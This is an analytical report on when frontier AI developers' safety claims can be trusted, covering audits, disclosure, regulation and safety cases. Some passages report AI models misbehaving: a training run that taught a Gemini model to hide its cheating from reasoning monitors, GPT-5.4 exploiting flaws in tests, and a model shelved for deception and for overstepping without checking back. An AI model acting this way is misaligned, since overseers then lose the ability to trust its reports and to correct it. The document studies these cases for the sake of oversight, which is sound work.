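Even an independent evaluator can be wrong about a company that hides information. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole company, whereas at the lower levels their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system.

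The first level is the best existing practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At the second, auditors need to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine a broader range of its risks. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

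Suppose one company in ten is hiding a serious problem. If an audit would expose such a problem 20% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance that the company is hiding one from 10% to about 8%. If the audit would expose it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. Readers who know only that "independent auditors found no serious problem" can't tell how likely the audit was to find one, so stating the level of assurance would be useful.

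An audit's depth is separate from its independence, since a developer's friends could carry out a very thorough audit and a completely independent critic might see only public documents. Brundage and colleagues address independence separately. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, companies to use standard terms that prevent them from shopping for a favorable auditor, and people to wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs in either direction. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

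Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think a finding should come with the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, METR's agreement that risks from Anthropic's July models were low is little evidence about models Anthropic has trained since.

### What would settle the question

Whether outside evaluation removes bias or relocates it depends partly on how developers treat evaluators who criticize them. Developers could publish a register of every evaluator they considered, showing whom they chose, on what terms, and whether they renewed the arrangement. If harsh evaluators lost access much more often than mild ones who did equally careful work, that would be strong evidence that developers were selecting for leniency.

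Researchers could test whether friendship affects findings by extending the proposed experiment on harmless hidden abilities. They would assign some models to evaluators who had spent six months inside the developer and others to equally skilled evaluators who had never visited. If the embedded evaluators missed more of the hidden abilities despite knowing the company better, embedding would have hurt their evaluations more than it helped.

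The uncertainty in the Belfer Center's results would be easier to reduce. Companies could confidentially show an outside body what they had done about a random 50 of the 154 findings without a documented response, which would be enough to estimate the share they had acted on to within about 11 percentage points. For future findings, evaluators could number each one, set a deadline for a reply, then repeat the test and publish whether the flaw was still there.

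Developers also find flaws themselves, so repeating the tests would not show whether the evaluators' reports caused the fixes. To find out, evaluators could collect a set of minor flaws, tell the developer about a random half of them, and test for all of them three months later. If the developer fixed 60% of the reported flaws and 30% of the others, about 40 flaws in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Evaluators should report dangerous flaws immediately and leave those out of the experiment, so it would not show how developers respond to findings that could delay a release.

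## What disclosure of interests and of evidence achieves

Outside evaluators usually see more than they can publish, so most readers still depend on what a developer agrees to disclose. A developer can disclose its interests, such as its testers' shares in the company, and its evidence, such as every test they ran. Readers who know about the shares have a reason to be wary, but they need the tests to find out whether the testers got the answer wrong.

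### Disclosing an interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether people can allow for an adviser's conflict of interest once they know about it. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each of them also got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. The researchers paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was high, and they warned only some of the guessers that their adviser wanted a high guess. The approximate averages were:

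| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, without a warning | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, with a warning | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased. Guessers who were warned about the conflict took about $6 off the advice, compared with about $3 for those who weren't, but the larger discount didn't cancel the extra exaggeration, and the warned guessers earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because they felt that the warning had freed them from the duty to be impartial.

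These advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, while a developer publishes many reports, and METR's reviewers may examine each one. Disclosure can also work better when people can remove the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them when they could. A developer can't avoid profiting from its models, but it could stop paying its testers in shares.

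Readers take disclosed interests into account. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether the summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health or no one as the funder. The physicians could tell good trials from bad ones and were much more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But naming a drug company roughly halved the odds that they would prescribe it, compared with naming the National Institutes of Health. If half of them would have prescribed a drug after a government-funded trial, only about a third would have prescribed it after an identical company-funded trial.

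The physicians discounted well-designed company trials about as much as poor ones. Because the trials were invented, nobody can say whether the discount was too large on average. But Casini and Landes argue against discounting trials uniformly in this way, since a rigorous trial leaves a sponsor less room to influence the result. Jeffrey Drazen, then the editor of the journal that published the study, replied that physicians should believe the data and judge a trial by its design. That is good advice for someone with the full protocol and results, but a summary leaves out many of the choices through which a sponsor could have influenced the trial.

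The two experiments suggest that people know in which direction to correct for a conflict of interest, but not how far.

### The FrontierMath case

Late disclosure of an interest can cause problems of its own. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, up from less than 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

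Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's announcement. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own tests on the model.

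When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This result doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but a safety test could have the same weakness. Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part and prompted readers to ask who had seen the answers. Even then, readers would have needed a test on problems that OpenAI had never seen to know whether the score was right.

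Contracts can still hide such interests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with outside testers, which treat the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. A tester who signed such an agreement could publish research only after OpenAI approved it in writing, and would need permission even to tell readers about that condition. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the extracts, because readers now know that the condition exists.

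### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that sellers will often disclose their evidence even when no law requires it. Suppose a test gives each company's model a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). All five grades are equally common, and a company may stay silent but can't lie. If readers assume that a silent company is average, they give it a 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 do better by publishing. The silent companies then have grades of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Once readers realize this, companies with a 3 publish too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s also publish. In the end only companies with a 1 stay silent, so readers can infer the grade of any company that doesn't publish.

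Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for AI safety tests, readers could treat every missing result as the worst possible one, and developers would have a strong reason to report every result. But it can fail for at least three reasons.

Companies may have an innocent reason for keeping the details of a test secret, which is that publishing them would help rivals. Suppose this hurts a company as much as losing two grades. If only the companies with a 5 publish, the silent ones average 2.5. A company with a 4 would have the equivalent of a 2 if it published, so it stays silent, and readers can't tell it from a company with a 1.

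Readers may also not know whether a company ran the test at all. Suppose that half the companies never did, and that their models would have scored 3 on average. Readers then can't tell a company that withheld a 1 or a 2 from one that never ran the test. They would estimate the grade of any company that publishes nothing at about 2.6, so a company with a 2 does better by withholding its result, while one with a 3 will still publish.

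Finally, readers may be too trusting. If they keep giving silent companies a 3, companies with a 1 or a 2 never have a reason to publish.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this last possibility in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One participant saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. Another participant then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accuracy. The people who had seen the number earned more when the guess was high, and they usually revealed high numbers and hid low ones. After a silence, guessers tended to guess too high, and the people hiding the numbers correctly expected this. Guessers became more skeptical when the researchers told them the right answer after each round.

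Readers of system cards rarely get that kind of feedback, because results a developer leaves out seldom come to light later. They also rarely know which tests the developer ran, and developers have some good reasons for secrecy, especially about weapons. Unraveling is therefore likely to be weak in AI, and a developer can leave out a bad result without readers assuming the worst.

A rule can make developers' silence more informative without requiring them to publish results. If they had to list every test they ran, readers would at least know when a result was missing.

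### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows that an outside body can learn a lot in confidence, though little of it may reach the public. The investigation ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

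METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October.

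Some of the supporting evidence is public. Anthropic keeps its own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Readers can see how much this figure depends on METR's choices. Brinsa reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. According to Lorica, the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

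Disclosure also lets readers see that some of the evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees used emoji to estimate how much faster Anthropic's best internal model made them at their own work, and the average was about 12 times. METR gave these polls little weight, but someone who knew only that "staff surveys support the finding" might have given them far more.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR could still say which findings depended heavily on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

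The redacted evidence probably did not move METR's central estimate very far, because the published benchmark analysis alone gives a factor of 1.9, close to METR's overall judgment of about two. It may have mattered more for METR's other conclusions. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would clearly stop research from speeding up further. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have little means of checking one of METR's most worrying conclusions.

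METR's statement about the redactions removes one of the obstacles to unraveling, because readers know that the missing evidence exists and that it matters. They still don't know whether Anthropic had a good reason to remove it. Anthropic's reason is plausible for at least some of the material, since detailed evidence about how AI speeds up research could help a rival speed up its own. Withholding that evidence also suits Anthropic commercially, since a lead over rivals is worth money, and Chan and Huamani note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

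The redactions are not a sign that the hidden evidence contradicts METR, which saw that evidence before reaching its conclusion. Anthropic did not control the conclusion. The redactions also did not make the result look reassuring, because METR could still report that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which it could say only because it had also read the private version.

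Statements about redaction also help readers compare how much different reports leave out. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The lighter review by Jurkovic and colleagues contained no redactions, and the changes they made after hearing from Anthropic did not alter their conclusions. Without these statements, readers might have assumed that all three publications left out about the same amount.

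### Publishing evidence or showing it in confidence

Cotra argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly because developers' claims about losing control of AI are not yet specific enough to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. If an evaluator confirmed in private that a company's safeguards were "adequate", readers would still not know what the safeguards did.

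Cotra also expects publication to help developers learn from each other. Researchers at AI companies already read each other's system cards and risk reports to learn how they train and monitor models, but these documents are usually not detailed enough for readers to copy the methods. Scientists outside the companies would benefit too. Cotra points out that their incentives differ from those of company employees, because a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less from faster progress. In the earlier example of a model that the company would release and the public would not, these scientists would be closer to the public's position.

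Anthropic argues for giving evaluators confidential access because some information about safety would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It proposes to show evaluators much more than it could publish and let them report evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

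Cotra's argument and Anthropic's both rest partly on the fact that rivals learn from what a developer publishes. Whether this is good depends on what they learn. If Anthropic published a better way to catch misbehaving AI agents, a rival that copied it would become safer, but a rival that copied the uses of AI that had most improved Anthropic's training would develop AI faster. METR's assessment is therefore an especially hard case for Cotra's proposal, because publishing the evidence about the danger could add to the danger. Evidence about how a company monitors its agents or designs its staff surveys should usually be easier to publish.

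Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face described its methods in an appendix but left out the investigators' prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report could still interpret the incident about as well as Cotra could. The same is not true for readers of the assessment of Anthropic's research.

Whether a demand for full publication would help readers depends on how companies would react. If they would show evaluators just as much as before, publishing everything would clearly be better for readers. If they would show evaluators only what they were willing to publish, METR might never have seen the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. This is probably right while access is voluntary. A legal right of access would change this,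 because companies could no longer respond to publication by showing evaluators less. Mowshowitz also thinks that the US Congress should demand the full report.

Showing the full report to more people in confidence would be a compromise. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argues that this is no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. The committee could at least ask a second group of experts whether the unpublished evidence supports METR's conclusions.

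Redactions could also expire. Figures about how Anthropic trained its models in October 2026 may be very valuable to a rival that month but much less so two years later, when scientists could still use them to check METR's judgment. Releasing them then would be too late to influence decisions about those models, but an evaluator who knows that others will eventually see the evidence has more reason to be careful. One confidentiality clause in OpenAI's contract extracts similarly lapses after two years for information that isn't a trade secret.

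### What the law requires developers to publish

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a legal duty to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. A developer can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

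Signatories to the code must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. They need only publish summaries of the report and their safety framework, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code therefore relies mostly on confidential disclosure to a regulator. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

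California's law SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

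SB 53 requires a developer to explain its own redactions. This resembles METR's right to comment on redactions, except that SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to say whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The prohibition is probably easier to apply to an invented test result than to a true statement that leaves out a doubt, such as Anthropic's statement that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2".

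New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish a complete list of its safety tests, including abandoned ones, or to say whether its testers own shares in the company. The rules make it harder to publish nothing, but a developer can still comply by publishing a summary of the results it prefers.

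### How to tell whether disclosure rules work

Some evidence from medicine suggests that disclosure rules can change what researchers claim. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials that a US government institute had funded to test treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers generally had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Registration probably made it harder to pick a favorable outcome after seeing the data. But ordinary care for heart disease had also improved, which may have left new treatments less room to help.

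Comparisons over time can be misleading. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that this cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%, and the policy became a standard example of successful disclosure. Ho and colleagues (2019) examined more data and found that a salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in Southern California before the grades appeared. After accounting for the outbreak, they found no clear sign that the grades had reduced illness.

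Researchers could make the same mistake about SB 53. If risk reports improve after 2026, the cause might be the law, better testing methods or criticism from METR. A regulator could find out by randomly choosing half the sections of each forthcoming risk report and requiring complete test logs for them. Logs too dangerous to publish could go to an outside evaluator. A panel with access to all the evidence would then judge how well it supported each section's conclusions, without knowing which sections had required logs. The panel should also record how definite the conclusions were, because a developer can avoid unsupported claims by making vaguer ones.

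Disclosure should improve developers' claims and also help readers judge which ones to believe. To test whether it helps readers, researchers could show people safety claims known to be true or false, perhaps about models with deliberately hidden abilities. One group would see only the claims, a second would also learn about the developer's interests, a third would see the claims with the full test results, and a fourth would get all of this information. If learning about the interests lowered confidence in true and false claims equally, it would make readers more suspicious but no better at spotting false claims. The physicians in Kesselheim's study reacted to funding in much this way, so disclosing interests without evidence might well not help readers tell true claims from false ones.

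## When a developer's assessment of its own system is credible

A developer is often best placed to produce evidence about the safety of its own system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their own systems deeply. Its members have an interest in saying so, but there are good reasons to agree.

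One reason to credit a developer's assessment is its expertise with its own system. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 does better in long hacking exercises when the harness condenses earlier work so that the model keeps what it needs. An outsider who didn't know to include this feature would underestimate the model.

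Developers also see dangers earlier. OpenAI thinks structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which means judging the model while it is still changing.

Some tests are possible only during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of its cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Someone who tested only the finished model might have measured the 36.4%, but could not have known the starting figure.

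The same access gives developers many chances to reach the answer they want. Seven conditions make that harder.

### Tests that could have gone the other way

A company that sets its tests and thresholds in advance can't quietly adjust them to suit the result. OpenAI's framework defined a Critical level of cybersecurity ability before the company assessed Astra. To avoid calling the model Critical, OpenAI would have had to dispute its own evidence or change a public document.

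But a plan can't include a test that nobody has invented. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions from monitors. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark for it didn't exist. So companies need to be able to change their plans, and they can keep most of the benefit of planning ahead if they date each change, explain it and report the results under both the old rule and the new one.

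Reporting every run prevents a company from showing only its best result. But it can be difficult to decide what counts as a run, because testers sometimes have good reasons to throw results out. According to OpenAI, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. The exclusions were reasonable, but readers need both figures to see how much they changed the estimate. A company could also exclude results to turn a worrying score into a reassuring one. This would be harder if software logged every run and someone outside the testing team had to approve each exclusion.

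A company also has reason to be careful if it expects others to repeat its tests. To make this possible, OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state:

- the claim that the test is meant to support;
- the exact system, including its tools and safeguards;
- the number of attempts, the time and the computing budget;
- the methods used to draw out the model's abilities;
- the checks for cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance.

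The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating tests often reveals coding errors, biased scoring and surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. But repeating a test requires a nearly identical version of the model, and even then the answers vary from run to run.

Repeating a random sample of tests usually catches widespread misreporting but can easily miss a single false result. Suppose an outsider repeats ten of a company's 100 tests, chosen at random. If the company misreported twenty results, the outsider has a 90% chance of repeating at least one of those tests. If it misreported only one, the chance is 10%. This supports the more common practice, which the Forum describes, of repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

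Repeating a weak test doesn't correct its flaws. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Two teams that both stopped at 10 million tokens would have agreed on a result that underestimated the model.

### Critics, penalties and track records

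Internal critics can examine evidence that the company won't show anyone else. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the company's 2025 sabotage report, and Anthropic published the review, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, beside the report. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account from Anthropic's side, the team had all the information the report's authors had, checked the facts, reanalyzed many of the results and wrote a critique. The critics disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion, as METR did in its own review. Bowman and colleagues did not endorse every concern, but they say that drafting the report and the two reviews led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

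A lack of objections from a developer's internal reviewers is reassuring only if they would have felt free to object. Suppose one safety report in five has a serious flaw, and the reviewers notice such flaws 80% of the time. If they always speak up, a review with no serious objection lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 5%. If they fear for their careers and mention only 30% of the serious flaws they notice, the chance falls only to about 16%.

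Anthropic's pilot was an easy test of its critics' freedom because their criticism couldn't delay a product. Anthropic (2025) explains that the report was "not currently load-bearing" under its policy, because Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold. For its later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic let both the stress-testing team and its technical employees in general read the redacted text. That gave more people a chance to notice a false statement, though they would also need a safe way to report one.

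Penalties for false statements give a company a reason to be honest even when nobody inside it objects, but they have to be large to work. Suppose hiding a bad result saves a company $100 million, and a regulator has a one-in-five chance of discovering it. Leaving aside damage to the company's reputation, the fine would have to exceed $500 million for hiding the result to lose money on average. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

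Legal penalties can also lead companies to promise less. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect. The framework defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed scaling policy remained voluntary. Anthropic could fully comply with the framework without doing much of what its scaling policy promised.

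A developer's assessment of its own system is more credible if the developer has a track record that readers can check. Developers can't build one from predictions about catastrophes that don't happen, but they could publish smaller predictions with each model, such as the score an outside laboratory will get or the number of ways around the safeguards that outsiders will find in the first month. Suppose a company gives 20 ranges and says it is 90% confident in each. About 18 should contain the right answer. If only 12 do, the company is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 2,000 tries. However, easy predictions would make any company look good, and a good record is less informative once the staff or test methods have changed.

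### Admissions against interest

A statement that harms the speaker's interests is easier to believe than one that serves them. For this reason, American courts may admit a second-hand statement they would normally exclude if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. A company might cite safety to excuse a delay that had other causes, but it would be unlikely to call its own model deceptive.

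The decision also makes OpenAI's approvals more informative, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a process is able to stop something until it does. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it that day. The case is therefore better evidence that OpenAI acts on bad results than that it discloses them voluntarily.

Google volunteered its training error, but it had less to lose by doing so, because the run was small and was not part of any model that Google sells. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also uses the error to support Google's policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. The disclosure was still valuable because it gave other developers measurements of how training can teach a model to hide misbehavior.

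Admitting a minor fault can lead people to trust a company's later, more important claims. Suppose half of companies are candid, and the other half admit small faults so that people will believe them about large ones. If 80% of the candid companies and 60% of the others would publish a minor error, an admission raises the chance that a company is candid only from 50% to 57%. If the admission would mean losing a major product, and 50% of the candid companies but only 5% of the others would make it, the chance rises to 91%.

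A company that is candid about one thing can still be mistaken about another. Google also reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. The admission about training is a small reason to think that Google believes this, but has no bearing on how well Google measured the acceleration.

### Commitments that developers changed or missed

Several developers have weakened or missed commitments meant to make their assessments credible. Gallagher draws on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

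xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model with a score of 49%. Even on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move a score by three percentage points, so that result hardly shows that the model was under the limit.

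In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level, and the company acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet the requirement. It said that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. On that reading, whether the safeguards were required depended on an ability that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for.

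Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. That same month, it released a version of Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model. In an earlier case, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google replied that it had tested the model before release, which may be true, but it had also made international commitments to report on its models' abilities and limits.

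In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds, citing its competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found the same retreat at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and called it "moving the goalposts".

The Midas Project's record covers only companies' failures to keep their commitments, so it can't show what share they keep. But anyone can check most of the cases against public documents, and the companies mostly dispute what their rules meant rather than what they did. A threshold fixed in advance is therefore much more credible if someone outside the company decides what it means.

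Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its strict thresholds also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. The more a company stands to lose if its model crosses a threshold, the more its testers stand to gain from finding that it hasn't. Dropping the pause relieves this pressure but leaves less reason to care what the test finds. It would be better to keep the pause and have the tests run by people who would lose nothing from it.

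### Safety cases and confirmation bias

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. To make one, a developer divides a broad claim, such as "this model cannot escape the company's control", into smaller ones, such as "monitoring would detect an attempt", and gives evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models show new and complex behavior as they become more capable.

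Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in a 2011 paper that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

She drew on the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case that should have identified this danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left many hazards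 unresolved without making this clear to its customer, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work anyway.

One bad safety case doesn't show that safety cases usually mislead, and the fuel and hot pipe it covered were dangerous before anyone wrote it. An unstructured report can be just as biased, with mistakes that are harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum lists several mistakes that reviewers should look for in a safety argument, including selective use of evidence and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

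Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Bowman and colleagues similarly called their document a risk report, to emphasize that they were describing the existing level of risk rather than arguing that it met a preset standard. A new name alone probably does little to make an assessment more credible. A company could do more by paying a second team to write the strongest case that the model is dangerous, and publishing that case alongside its own assessment.

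### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation, which Freedman and Hadfield contrast with AI, also relies partly on self-assessment. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, and this arrangement failed badly at Boeing. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

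A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who answered reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

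Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The Seattle Times reported that the final version could move the tail about four times as far as the safety assessment given to the FAA had stated. An AI developer makes the same kind of mistake if it relies on tests of an earlier model after a large increase in performance.

In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The prospect of penalties that large had not prevented the 737 MAX failure. Delegating safety checks to manufacturers can still work, since the FAA has long relied on it and flying is very safe. But the FAA has the legal power to demand evidence and refuse approval, and no American regulator has that power over a new AI model.

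### Two claims with the same conclusion

Suppose that two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each announce that their new model poses a low risk of helping anyone build a weapon.

| Condition | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and threshold | Published before testing | Announced with the result |
| Runs | All logged and reported | One score reported |
| Reproducibility | An outside laboratory repeated the key tests | Test details are secret |
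| Internal critics | Protected by contract, with their review published uncut | None mentioned |
| Penalty for a false statement | At most $1 million | At most $1 million |
| Track record | 18 of 20 earlier predictions correct | No predictions |
| Costly conclusions | Canceled a release last year | None known |

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models like these are dangerous and 800 are safe. Alder's tests miss 20% of the dangerous models and pass 90% of the safe ones, leaving 40 dangerous models and 720 safe ones. Its internal critics catch half of those 40, and the outside laboratory catches a quarter of the remaining 20. For simplicity, suppose that neither objects to a safe model. Alder would then announce a low risk for 15 dangerous models and 720 safe ones, so a model that it announces as low-risk has about a 2% chance of being dangerous.

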